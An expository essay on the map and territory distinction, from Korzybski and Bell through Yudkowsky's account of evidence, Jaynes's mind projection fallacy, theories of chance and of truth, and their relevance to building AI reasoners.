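# The map and territory distinction and its use in designing AI reasoners

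## What a map and a territory are

In the map and territory distinction, a map is any representation that a person, an animal or a machine holds of some part of the world, and the territory is the world that the map describes. The phrase comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States and presented it to an audience of mathematicians in 1931. His followers brought it into wider academic use, and it later became standard among rationalists, a mostly online community of people who study how to reason well. Theorists of artificial intelligence took it up to ask how a machine can model a world that includes the machine itself, a question that paper maps hardly raise.

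Suppose a walker in a national park has a paper map. A blue line on the map stands for a creek, and closely spaced contour lines stand for a steep hill. If a flood carries off a footbridge, the map still shows it, and any path the printer left out is still there in the park. The walker can correct the map with a pencil, but that doesn't change the park.

The LessWrong essay *The Territory* describes how its writer nearly confused a map with the territory on a hike, unlikely as that mistake seems. Lost and without a phone signal, the writer held the map at eye level and tried to get from one labelled line to another, checking the map more often as the distress grew. Then, probably out of tiredness, the writer lowered it a little and saw a creek to the left and a steep hill ahead. The blue line on the map was a drawing of that creek. From then on the writer mostly watched the ground, used the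 map to predict what would come next, and soon found the car.

Beliefs work the same way. Someone who believes that the chemist shuts at six has a map of the chemist's hours, but the shop may actually shut at five. A theory of the tides is a map of the sea. A weather model is a map made of numbers, one set for each cell of a grid, and a storm in the model produces no real rain. All of these maps are also things in the world. A paper map has a weight, a belief is a state of a brain, and a weather model runs on a computer that uses electricity. The short essay *maps are simple* points out that maps exist and so belong to the territory, but this does not make a map the same thing as the territory it describes.

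### Korzybski and Bell

Mathematicians in the early 1930s disagreed about infinity and about what counts as a proof. In *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics*, Korzybski (1931) traced these disagreements to careless uses of the verb "to be". He read the paper to the American Mathematical Society in New Orleans and reprinted it two years later in *Science and Sanity*, the founding book of general semantics, his programme for improving how people think by changing how they use language.

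The map comes in as an illustration. Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east. Suppose that a mapmaker puts them down as Dresden, Paris, Warsaw. A traveller who relies on the sheet will waste effort, and in an emergency may come to harm. Korzybski describes the fault as one of structure, by which he means relations and order. On a correct map Dresden lies between the other two, as it does on the ground. The dots need not resemble the cities in any other respect. He then sets down his propositions: a map's structure may or may not be similar to the territory's, similar structures share their logical characteristics, and "a map is not the territory". (A further one, which he credits to the philosopher Josiah Royce, concerns an ideal map that would contain a map of itself.)

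From the start, Korzybski paired the famous line with a claim about structure. In one sentence of his 1933 book, he wrote that a map is not the territory, but that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. He also concluded that structure is the only possible content of knowledge. His example of three cities on a line does not support so broad a conclusion, and the distinction between map and territory does not depend on it.

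Korzybski also held that a map leaves things out, though the usual wording isn't his. In a passage quoted in the course text *Reading: Abstraction*, *Science and Sanity* treats the object a person sees as an abstraction from a physical event, and the object's name as a further abstraction. Each step carries over less than the one before. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay by a map scholar, attributes the sentence "A map does not represent all of a territory" to S. I. Hayakawa, an English professor who popularised general semantics in 1939. Hayakawa's version also dropped the claim about similar structure, which was a real loss because without it, people are warned about maps but given no reason to use them.

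The mathematician Eric Temple Bell published his own epigram, "The map is not the thing mapped", in *Numerology* (1933). Korzybski's line came first, at least in public, though writers sometimes treat the two men as having reached the idea independently. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* suggests that Bell may have attended Korzybski's fifteen-minute talk in New Orleans. The biographer Bruce Kodish confirms in *Korzybski* (2011) that Bell was there and had read the paper in advance. Korzybski also printed a quotation from Bell at the head of a chapter.

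Bell's use of the idea is the clearer of the two. His target was the belief that things are numbers. Take a group of men, he suggests, and give each one a number so that the older of any two men always has the larger number. Anyone can now settle who is older by comparing numbers and never looking at the men. Mathematicians call such a match an isomorphism: the relations among the items on one side reproduce the relations among the items on the other. It would still be absurd to conclude that a man is a number. Bell asks whether even the drunkest driver ever took his map for the countryside and tried to reach the next town by crawling across the paper. (The lost hiker came nearer to this than Bell thought possible.)

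He also points out that no map charts every pebble, so its user has to guess what lies between the marked points. A driver who guesses this way at night and meets an unmarked precipice will probably be killed. Guessing what lies beyond the edge of the map is worse. The same area can also have a road map, a geological map and dozens more, each useless for the purposes of the others. A walker doesn't need a map that shows the bedrock, for example, so a missing detail is a defect only relative to some use.

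### Beliefs as maps that the world draws

Korzybski and Bell compare a finished map with its territory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose essays became the core reading of the forum LessWrong, also asks how the map came to match it. A guess can have the right structure by luck, but the person guessing would have no reason to rely on it.

*What Is Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses the example of untied shoelaces. Sunlight bounces off the laces, and some of it enters a walker's eye. The retina turns the light into nerve impulses, the visual areas of the brain build a model from them, and the walker believes that the laces are untied. Every step is physical. If the laces had been tied, a different pattern of light would have reached the eye and the brain would have ended up in a different state. Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event that a chain of causes has "entangled" with the subject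 of someone's inquiry. "Entangled" here means only that causes have brought two things into correlated states, and does not refer to quantum physics.

An object's state is evidence about something else only if the two are correlated. A machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps at losing ones. The same sunlight falls on a rock, but the rock ends up in much the same state whether the laces are tied or not, so nobody can learn about the laces from it, though they could from photographic film. Yudkowsky applies this to stubbornness, arguing that a belief that stays the same whatever its holder sees is no better than an eye that is blind because its retina stays in the same state whatever light comes in.

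Words on paper can also pass the test. In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, a curious person faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The person lists all the signs on the boxes, reasons from them, and writes at the bottom of the page that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. That written figure is evidence about the boxes because different signs would have led to a different figure. If the person had written the figure first and then looked for signs to support it, it would not have been evidence about the diamond.

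Yudkowsky also makes the point with a parable about a shepherd who wants to know whether any sheep are still out at dusk. He drops a pebble into a bucket as each sheep leaves the fold and takes one out as each returns, so an empty bucket means an empty pasture. The bucket is a map even though it has no mind, and a flap of cloth that released a pebble whenever a sheep brushed past could do the shepherd's part. One morning the bucket already has pebbles in it, and that evening the shepherd spends hours looking for sheep that do not exist. The method depends on the sheep controlling the pebbles, so a visitor is wrong to suppose that extra pebbles would bring extra sheep.

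One event can help cause another without the two being correlated, as a reader's example in the comments under *What Is Evidence?* shows. Two cards from a shuffled deck lie face down, and a reliable being has promised to put a monument on the Moon if and only if their colours match. The being looks at both cards, so the right-hand card is now among the causes of what happens on the Moon. Yet an onlooker who turns that card over and finds it red learns nothing about the monument, whose probability stays at 25/51. If she had already seen that the left-hand card was red, she would now know that the monument will be built. Yudkowsky's more technical definition of evidence allows for this. It requires mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured relative to what the observer does not yet know. Whether an event is evidence thus depends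 on the question and the observer's other knowledge, as well as on the causal chain.

Philosophers also use the word "evidence" in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have expected evidence to fill several roles, some of them in tension, and the first role it discusses is justifying belief. A footprint that nobody has found fits Yudkowsky's definition, but it doesn't justify anyone's belief. His account is best read as describing how a map becomes accurate, which is the part that someone designing a reasoner needs first.

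### Changing the map: an example with numbers

The rest of the vocabulary comes from probability theory. An agent is anything that takes in data and uses them to choose what to do, such as a driver or a program. A percept is one piece of those data. A hypothesis is a possible description of the world to which the agent assigns a probability. The prior is the probability it assigns before the percept arrives. Bayesian updating is the rule for calculating a new probability from the prior and the percept.

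A driver is heading for a bridge that may be closed. She has heard talk of repairs, so she gives "closed" a prior probability of 0.2 and "open" 0.8. Then she notices that the oncoming lane is empty. She puts the probability of an empty lane at 0.9 if the bridge is closed, since little traffic could be coming the other way, and at 0.3 if it is open, since the road is often quiet.

There are two ways for her to see an empty lane. The bridge is closed and the lane is empty with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The bridge is open and the lane happens to be empty with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Together these make 0.42. She has in fact seen an empty lane, so she drops every case in which a car appeared and asks what share of the remaining 0.42 belongs to "closed":

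P(closed | empty lane) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The upright bar means "given". Her probability is part of her map, and it has more than doubled without any change in the bridge, which is the territory.

She may also be further from the truth than before. If the bridge is open, 0.43 is a worse estimate than 0.2, although she made no mistake in reaching it. Open bridges have quiet spells, so an empty lane can mislead her. She can rely on the average, however. If a car had come towards her, the same rule would have lowered her estimate to 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. She expects an empty lane with probability 0.42 and a car with probability 0.58, and the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.2, her prior. She cannot know before looking which way her estimate will move; if she did, she should already have changed it. A glance at the lane gives her on average about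 0.18 of a bit of information, out of the 0.72 of a bit she would gain by learning for certain whether the bridge is open.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that it left out interpretation, meaning how a person's existing mental models affect what they take a sight to mean. In the earlier example, the figures 0.9 and 0.3 reflect the driver's interpretation. A second driver, who knows that this road is nearly always deserted at dawn, might put both figures at 0.9. Seeing the same empty lane then leaves her probability at 0.18/0.90, or 0.2, where it began, so for her the empty lane is not evidence. The same light reaches both drivers' eyes, but they interpret it differently because their existing maps differ.

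### Three distinctions that are easily taken for this one

The distinction between a word and the object it names is the closest to that between map and territory, and Korzybski treated the two as parallel: "Words are not the things they represent." Kodish reprints Korzybski's story of a sea voyage on which he told a visitor that the word "chair" was perfectly solid and could be sat on safely, then sat on the real chair, which collapsed. Unlike a map, however, a single word is neither correct nor incorrect, and *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* criticizes Korzybski for shifting between words, whole languages and the things people say in them.

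Analytic and synthetic sentences are both representations, but they differ in what their truth depends on. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because it is true through the meanings of its words, while "the bridge is closed" is synthetic because its truth depends on the bridge.

The distinction between appearance and reality is closer to that between map and territory, since it also contrasts something in the observer with something that does not depend on her. But a stick half under water looks bent even to someone who rightly believes it is straight, so how a thing looks can differ from what a person's map shows. *The Territory* uses "territory" for whatever is made of something other than one's own perceptions and interpretations, which is nearly the same contrast, but the writer adds in the discussion below the essay that people's minds are part of the territory too. The stick's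 bent look, for example, is an event in a brain, and someone can have a true or false belief about it.

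## Treating features of a description as features of the world

The mind projection fallacy is the error of treating a feature of one's own description, or of one's own state of knowledge, as a feature of the thing described. For example, two drivers who see the same empty lane can assign different probabilities to the bridge ahead being closed. These probabilities describe what the drivers know, but people easily talk as if one of them were a property of the bridge. The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes named the fallacy, and in *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989) he compares it to a film projector, which makes marks on a small strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen.

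In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) recalls that a certain style of argument had bothered him for about forty years before he realised, late in 1987, that all his examples contained the same error. As an undergraduate, he had been taught that because we cannot tell identical particles apart, they behave differently than they would if we could. Identical particles do behave differently, but Jaynes objected to explaining their behaviour by something that people are unable to do.

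Jaynes describes two forms of this error. In the first, people mistake something they imagined for a real property of nature, as when they put a god in charge of the weather. In the second, they take their own ignorance as a sign that nature itself is undetermined. He thinks much talk of "randomness" makes the second mistake. Statisticians call a series of data random as though randomness were a property like mass, but a programmer could write a hundred deterministic programs whose output looks just as random. Only someone who has the program that produced a series can predict its next number.

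### A coin under a hand

Ann tosses a coin, traps it under her hand and peeks. It shows heads, so she gives heads a probability of 1. Ben has not looked and says 0.5. The coin lies still throughout. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Subjective probability*, uses nearly the same case to argue that probability is in the mind. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The coin has landed and shows one face.
2. Ann says 1 and Ben says 0.5, and both are right to do so, given what they have seen.
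3. A property of the coin has one value at a time, whoever is looking.
4. So the probability that Ann and Ben are stating is not a property of the coin.
5. The only relevant difference between Ann and Ben is what they know.
6. So the probability describes what each of them knows.

One objection is that a property can have different values for different observers. A train's velocity is zero for a passenger and a hundred kilometres an hour for a cow in a field, but velocity isn't in the mind, because it is a relation between the train and another body. Probability could likewise be a relation between a statement and a body of information. Jaynes could accept this, since he treats probability theory as a kind of logic that leads from information to conclusions. It also explains why Yudkowsky insists that "subjective" does not mean arbitrary, since Ben can't make heads any likelier by feeling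 confident. The argument still holds, because the probability depends on information that Ben has and the coin doesn't.

Jaynes reserves another word, frequency, for the property that people do find in the world. A person's probability for an event can differ from every frequency they consider possible. Suppose Ben knows that a coin is weighted to land heads either 80% or 20% of the time, but has no idea which. His probability for heads on the first toss is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, although he knows the coin won't land heads half the time. If the first toss comes up heads, his probability for heads on the second rises to 0.34/0.5, or 0.68, even though the coin's weighting hasn't changed.

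People make a related mistake when they read a conditional probability as a physical influence. Jaynes's example is an urn from which someone draws balls blindfold without putting them back. If the urn holds ten balls and only one is red, drawing red first rules out red on the second draw, because the first draw changed what was in the urn. Learning that the second ball was red also rules out red on the first draw, even though the second draw cannot have affected the first. With M red balls among N, the probability that one draw is red, given that the other is red, is (M − 1)/(N − 1), whichever of the two is known.

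Keeping knowledge and physics apart also helps with calculations. Jaynes takes sugar that is dissolving in water and is thicker on the left. Water molecules batter each sugar molecule equally from both sides, so its average drift, worked out from the forces alone, is zero. Yet the sugar spreads to the right. Jaynes asks where a molecule now at position x probably was a short time τ ago. More molecules started on the crowded side, so it probably came from there. If n is the concentration and σ² the average squared distance a molecule moves in time τ, Bayes' rule puts its most probable earlier position at

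x + σ² × d(log n)/dx.

Its expected position a time τ from now is simply x. Dividing the difference by 2τ gives an average velocity, and multiplying that by n gives the flow of sugar:

flow = −(σ²/2τ) × dn/dx.

This is the standard law of diffusion, with the coefficient that Einstein derived less directly. The concentration is a fact about the water and the reason the sugar spreads. However, it exerts no force on any molecule, and the calculation uses it as evidence about where each one came from.

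### Chance in physics

Ann could find out how her coin had landed by looking at it. An atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a probability of roughly 5.5% of decaying within a year, and as far as anyone knows, there is no hidden fact she could uncover that would settle whether it will. Quantum theory gives such probabilities through the Born rule, a formula that uses the theory's description of a system to calculate how likely each measurement result is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory*, physicists have traditionally regarded these probabilities as objective because they take the theory to be fundamentally indeterministic. Loewer (2004) writes in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* that there is little agreement about what an objective chance is.

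The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, wanted both kinds of probability. He called a person's degree of belief "credence", and the probability in the world "chance". He connected them with what he named the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable person's credences before any evidence comes in, A an outcome, X the statement that the chance of A at some time is x, and E any other evidence that is admissible at that time. Then

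C(A | X and E) = x.

Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 50% should have a credence (degree of belief) of 50% in heads. Someone unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, a person gives 27% credence to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%, so their credence in heads is 62%.

Admissible evidence is, roughly, evidence that bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. A record of 86 heads in 100 earlier tosses is admissible. It should not change the credence of a person who remains certain that the chance is 50%, though Lewis allows that such certainty might be unreasonable. A witness's report of how the coin fell is inadmissible, and it should change that person's credence a great deal. Ben's credence of 0.5 for the weighted coin lacked this stability, since a single toss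 took it to 0.68.

In Lewis's account, chances also change with time. Suppose a walker enters a labyrinth at eleven and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start, 26% after some bad turns, and 78% after some good ones. When the walker gets there at 11:49, it becomes 100% and stays there. Likewise, the chance that Ann's coin has landed heads is already 1 while it lies under her hand, so Lewis would agree with Jaynes that Ben's 0.5 describes Ben. The argument from the covered coin is about credence, which Lewis already accepted is in the mind, so it can't show that there are no chances.

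Jaynes argues against chance on the grounds that no experiment could show that an event had no cause, only that nobody found one. He complains that physicists have stopped looking for causes because quantum theory implies there are none to find. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think that a cause exists, and the physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that certain hidden causes would have testable consequences.

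Two particles fly apart, and each meets a detector that can measure its spin along any of three directions 120° apart. When both detectors use the same direction, the results are always opposite. This would happen if each particle set out with a fixed result for every direction, opposite to the other particle's. But there are only two possible results, so at least two of the three directions would have to share one. Detectors set to different directions at random would then give opposite results at least one time in three. Quantum theory predicts one time in four, and Jaynes himself reports that all but one of the experiments of this kind had agreed with quantum theory.

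Jaynes replied that Bell had confused inference with influence, and offered the urn as proof. The reply fails because the urn meets the condition that Bell placed on hidden causes. Someone who knew the full order in which the balls would come out would learn nothing about the first from hearing about the second. An urn can therefore never produce the one-in-four result. Jaynes also suspected that Bell's condition leaves out some theories in which no influence travels faster than light, but it does not leave out theories in which the particles carry ready-made answers.

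A person who denies that chance is part of the world can still choose among several interpretations of quantum mechanics, each with a drawback. David Bohm's version is deterministic but lets distant things affect each other instantly. On the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in its own branch of reality, so nothing is left to chance, but its defenders have to explain why anyone should expect results in the proportions that the Born rule gives. Supporters of QBism, a view that grew out of quantum Bayesianism, treat even quantum probabilities as the personal degrees of belief of whoever uses the theory. Fuchs, Mermin and Schack (2013), in *An Introduction to QBism*, claim that this removes the paradoxes that have troubled the subject for ninety years. QBism is the closest of the three to the slogan that probability is in the mind, but I doubt it would have satisfied Jaynes, who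 wanted physics to describe what is happening when an atom emits light.

Other philosophers keep the concept of chance but explain it in terms of belief. Spohn, in *Chance and Necessity*, describes chance as a projection of belief onto the world, the same metaphor Jaynes used for a fallacy. Spohn's view reworks that of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who proved that anyone who thinks the order of a long run of tosses makes no difference will bet and learn exactly as if the coin had some unknown chance of heads. Ben's move from 0.5 to 0.68 is consistent with either account.

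Ordinary coins seem to have a chance of one half even if physics is deterministic. The result depends so finely on the speed and height of the toss that almost any reasonable spread of belief about these gives heads a probability of about one half. Because people with different prior beliefs arrive at nearly the same number, gamblers take it for a property of the coin. *Honesty in Inference*, an American Scientist review of Jaynes's book on probability, suggests that this agreement may be the root of the fallacy. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, builds an account of chance on the same fact. The figure of one half depends on both the sensitivity to speed and height, which is in the territory, and the spread of belief, which is in the map.

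So Ben's 0.5 is in his mind, and the tritium atom's 5.5% may be too, depending on which account of quantum theory is true. A reasoner can work without knowing which, because it needs credences either way and can set them using the Principal Principle if it comes to believe in any chances.

### Many levels in the map

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Reductionism*, argues that levels of description, like probability, are features of maps that people project onto the world. Engineers model a Boeing 747 using wings, lift and airflow, while physicists use quarks to model a collision of gold nuclei. The engineers' model may not represent quarks, but the aircraft is still made of them. A model of every quark in the aircraft would be more accurate, but it would contain the facts about the wings only implicitly, and someone would have to work out from the particles where the wings were. No computer could store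 such a model, so people use several coarser ones. On Yudkowsky's view, the levels belong to these models, and the aircraft itself has only the level of fundamental physics.

Yudkowsky recalls a man who said he was a former Navy gunner insisting that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because things at that speed obey Newton. Yudkowsky replied that relativity always gives the more accurate answer, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. The man had mistaken a fact about which theory is convenient to use at a given speed for a real division between things that obey Newton and things that obey relativity.

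A reader asked in the comments whether the mind of a cognitive scientist then exists only in the mind of a cognitive scientist. If high-level things like wings exist only in maps, the same should be true of minds, yet maps exist in minds. The difficulty goes away if the thesis denies only that wings and minds exist in addition to the particles. Wings and brains are then arrangements of quarks. Yudkowsky says as much when he explains that the laws of physics contain no separate causal entity for lift. Another commenter found this too weak to be worth stating because no sane person would deny it, although the gunner did. A third asked how anyone knows that there is a most basic level, and the essay offers no argument for that.

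### Patterns that different observers find

Another reader pointed out that something in the world must make the coarse maps work. A tank of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer who knows its pressure can predict whether it will burst. Most other ways of summarising the molecules in one number would be useless to her. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of minds would settle on many of the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them.

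In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell made the idea precise by defining what they call natural latents. For two small regions at opposite ends of the tank, a natural latent is a quantity that meets two conditions. Someone who knows the quantity can learn nothing more about one region by examining the other, and someone who examines either region alone can work out the quantity. In a settled gas, pressure and temperature together come close to meeting both conditions.

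Suppose a second observer's model has a different quantity, M, that meets the first condition. The natural latent can be calculated from either region alone. Given M, the two regions are independent, so the two calculated values must be independent too. But they are the same number, and a number can be independent of itself only if its value is certain. M therefore determines the natural latent. Any model that accounts for what the two regions have in common thus already includes the pressure, perhaps under another name. In real gases the conditions hold only approximately, so the conclusion does too.

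The proof assumes that both observers divide the tank into the same two regions and assign the same probabilities to what they might find in them. Critics of natural abstractions question such assumptions. To say that pressure is natural because it helps predict many other things, one must already have chosen those things. For example, somebody could in principle build a lamp that lights up when the number of molecules in a given litre is even. To anyone who cares about the lamp, whether that number is odd or even would matter more than pressure, though it otherwise looks useless. There could also be worlds in which two quite different sets of concepts are useful, with no way to translate between them.

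The lamp would be very hard to build, however, because miscounting a single molecule would make it fail. Balloons, eardrums and the walls of the tank all respond to pressure without anyone arranging it, and that difference is in the territory. What to predict depends on the observer, but the gas then determines which summaries can predict it. Agreement among people is weak evidence for any stronger claim, because people have much the same senses and needs. Agreement among systems with different sensors and tasks would be better evidence.

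### "The bridge is closed" and "I believe the bridge is closed"

In *Reductionism*, Yudkowsky also suggests that projection comes easily because having a belief feels like looking straight at reality. To recognize it as a belief, a person must form a second belief about the first.

A statement about the world and a statement about a program's beliefs have different subjects. Suppose a program in a car gives "the bridge is closed" a probability of 0.43. It can also store the statement "my stored probability that the bridge is closed is 0.43" and be nearly certain of it. A road crew can make the first statement false by reopening the bridge, which leaves the stored probability unchanged, and a memory fault can change the stored probability without affecting the bridge. The bridge may also be closed while the program doesn't believe it is. A program that stored both statements in the same form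 could not represent that possibility, so it would have no reason to check.

The reasoner could also become more confident without new evidence. Suppose its probability of 0.43 that the bridge is closed came from seeing an empty lane, as the driver's did. If it later finds "I believe the bridge is closed" in its memory and treats this as a new sighting of equal weight, its probability rises to 0.69. Reading the sentence twice more in the same way raises it to 0.87 and then 0.95.

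The remedy is to store a belief about a belief with its holder's name and its content in quotation marks, and to assert the content itself only when there is a reason to trust the holder. A second car's report that it believes the bridge is closed is evidence if that car has been to the bridge, but adds nothing if it only copied the first car's record.

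## What makes a map correct

A program that stores "the bridge is closed" can be wrong about the bridge. Most rationalists explain what "wrong" means here with the correspondence theory of truth, on which a belief is true if it matches the world and false otherwise. Children take a few years to grasp that beliefs can be false. *The Useful Idea of Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2012) describes an experiment in which a child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it, children under four say the box, where the marble is, while older children say the basket, where Sally believes it is.

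### Truth as correspondence

Yudkowsky borrows a formula from the logician Alfred Tarski: the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The formula looks trivial because both sides are in English, but in Sally's case the two sides are plainly different. Her belief is a pattern of activity in her brain, and the marble is a small plastic ball.

The formula doesn't explain what the match consists of. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, Tarski offered such sentences as a test that any definition of truth must pass, and rival theories pass it too. Deflationists think these sentences cover everything there is to say about truth. A correspondence theorist adds that a belief is true because it stands in some relation to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* reports a 2009 survey of 99 leading philosophy departments. Of the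 staff who answered, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence and 24.8% towards deflationism. Another 6.9% favoured epistemic theories, which define truth by what people could justify or come to know.

One objection to correspondence is that a belief about a cat doesn't resemble a cat, since the belief has no fur. The usual answer is that the resemblance lies in how the parts are arranged, much like Korzybski's "similar structure". Another objection is that no physical relation could link a thought to a distant galaxy or to next year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that difficulty affects every theory that says words and concepts are about things, so it gives no special reason to reject correspondence.

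A third difficulty is that some true statements are about what is absent. Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, gives the example "there are no hobbits", which is true although there seems to be nothing for it to match. One reply, which Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein worked out about a century ago, is that only the simplest sentences have to match facts, and "not p" is true whenever "p" fails to match one. The shepherd's bucket works this way, since an empty bucket is correct if no sheep are out. His rule of one pebble per sheep determines what the bucket stands for, and whether the bucket is correct then depends on how many sheep are out.

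Yudkowsky adds to the theory the chain of causes linking the shoelaces to the walker's belief about them. The chain explains why the belief matches the shoelaces by more than accident, but truth can't consist of such a chain, as one of his own examples shows. If someone sends a photon into the empty space between galaxies, the expansion of the universe eventually carries it past a horizon beyond which nothing can return to Earth. Yudkowsky holds that "the photon still exists" is true even then. People believe this because they have studied other photons, since nothing that happens to this one beyond the horizon can affect what they believe.

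He also asks whether a reasoner needs the word "true". He imagines an AI that works alone and stores a 98% probability that it is a clear day. If someone ships its computer to another continent and its camera shows a night sky, the AI can correct its memory without any concept of truth. It needs the concept for general rules, such as the rule that an accurate map of any city makes a traveller more likely to reach the airport on time. Anyone designing better ways of thinking needs rules of this kind.

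### Prediction in place of a territory

Gordon Seidoh Worley, another LessWrong writer, thinks the theory assumes too much. He argues in *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* that a person who judges a map by its match with the territory must already assume that there is a territory. They can't check this assumption first, because their test of truth depends on it. Some people assume a physical world and others a world of pure ideas, and each extra assumption is another chance to be mistaken. Worley says experience doesn't have to be assumed in this way, because even people who doubt their senses do so because of something they experienced. He therefore proposes that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts experience. The map is then a set of predictions, and the territory is experience.

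He also worries that talk of maps and territories suggests a mind separate from the world. He would keep the distinction only to name errors in which people confuse their thoughts with reality.

The correspondence theory requires fewer assumptions than Worley supposes. Kirkham (1998) points out in *The common essence of correspondence theories* that a person can hold both that truth is a match with facts and that facts depend on minds, as the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart did. One of Worley's commenters argued that the theory needs only some kind of territory, and that assumptions do no harm as long as people can revise them. Yudkowsky's argument for a territory also assumes little. His beliefs determine what he expects to see, but he is sometimes surprised, so something else must determine what he sees.

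Another commenter suggested that Worley had proposed a correspondence theory, with prediction as the relation and experience as the reality. Worley replied that, on his view, experience can be compared only with more experience, so there is no independent standard. The difference is real, and it matters when a map predicts well but isn't a good map, or the reverse.

A stopped clock that always shows ten o'clock gives the right answer to anyone who happens to look at ten. Worley can easily handle this case, since the clock will be wrong when someone looks again later. A harder case from the comments involves a person who meets only people who are clever, good at judging rare disasters, or both. Suppose that 30% of the whole population are both, 20% are only clever, 20% are only good judges, and 30% are neither. Then 60% of clever people are good judges, compared with 40% of everyone else.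 Among the people this person meets, 60% of the clever ones are still good judges, but so are all of those who aren't clever. The person will conclude that cleverness gets in the way of judgement, and meeting more people in the same way will keep confirming it.

When the commenter asked whether the conclusion would then be true for that person, Worley accepted that truth becomes subjective. He could instead have counted the experiences the person would have had in wider company, but those depend on people the person has never met, and so on the kind of independent standard he wanted to do without. The photon beyond the horizon is a harder case for his view, because no experience could ever bear on whether it still exists. People may still need to know whether things continue to exist past the horizon. Yudkowsky imagines a colony ship that will cross the same horizon before it lands, and nobody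 would send it if they thought it would vanish on the way.

The longest exchange in the comments concerned the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A large enough grid could contain patterns that reason. One commenter argued that one of these patterns could rightly believe that a complete list of the grid's cells exists, and that the list obeys four simple rules, without being able to write the list out. Worley objected that the pattern could infer such a list only from inside the grid, though the commenter had never claimed otherwise. Pressed further, Worley allowed that the pattern could treat the list as a hypothesis and grow almost certain of it. This leaves little of his case against correspondence, because the hypothesis is correct only if it describes the grid accurately.

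Another commenter described debugging as looking for the difference between how they think a program works and how it actually works. Suppose a programmer believes that a routine sorts names alphabetically, and it has passed all her tests. She has only tested lower-case names, and the routine puts every capital letter before the lower-case ones. Her belief has correctly predicted every result she has seen, but it is false, and she will find the bug sooner if she remembers that the program may differ from her belief about it.

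The same commenter recommended pluralism: people should use correspondence, prediction, coherence among beliefs and practical usefulness as so many ways of finding out what is true, let each check the others, and drop any that perform too badly. Worley answered that tools mislead people who use them outside their proper range, so a general theory is still worth having. As advice on how to inquire, the pluralist's is hard to fault, and it gives prediction its proper place, as the main way anyone checks a map. But these methods can check one another only if they are all trying to get the same thing right. (Some philosophers defend a bolder pluralism, on which truth itself is correspondence in physics and something else, such as coherence, in ethics.)

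### Maps that are nearly right

Correspondence theorists usually discuss single sentences that are either true or false. In *Some limitations of reductionism about epistemology*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that this leaves no room for approximate truth. He once asked an audience how probable it was that Darwin's theory of evolution is true, and someone answered 97%. But Darwin knew nothing of genetics, and some of what he wrote is surely false. If his theory consisted of a hundred independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.97 to the hundredth power, or about 5%. Ngo suggests that the person meant something more like a 97% chance that the theory is 97% true. He admits that nobody knows how to measure how close to true a theory is.

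Counting a theory's true sentences doesn't measure how correct it is, because the count depends on how someone divides the theory up. A writer who splits one false claim into ten makes the theory look worse without changing what it implies. A Bayesian can sometimes avoid this problem by replacing "Newton's theory of gravity is true" with a claim about the theory's errors, for example that it predicts a planet's position next year to within a certain angle. That claim is either true or false, so an agent can assign it a probability. However, the agent must then choose which errors matter. The small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory fails to explain matters to an astronomer testing theories of gravity but not to an engineer planning a bridge.

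Ngo's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to treating maps as lists of sentences than to correspondence. A paper map that puts every footpath ten metres too far east still corresponds to the park, and does so better than a map that is off by a kilometre, even though the sentence "the path crosses the creek at this exact point" is false on both.

### The territory as what maps have in common

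Jonathan Gorard, a mathematician who works on the Wolfram physics project, defines the territory by its maps, calling it "isomorphic to an equivalence class of its maps". He starts from the idea, familiar in the philosophy of science, that some theory shapes every observation. One physicist describes a system as particles and another as fields, and each description keeps some features and drops others. Gorard argues that objective reality contains no more information than all the models consistent with the data, together with the relations between them.

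Geometry provides a simple example of his idea. A hiker walks three kilometres east and four kilometres north, which puts her at (3, 4) on an ordinary grid. Turning the grid so that one axis points at her destination changes the coordinates to (5, 0). The coordinates depend on the grid, but her distance from the start is five kilometres on both. A feature that stays the same when we translate between maps, as the pressure of a gas did for observers with different models, is a better candidate for a feature of the world.

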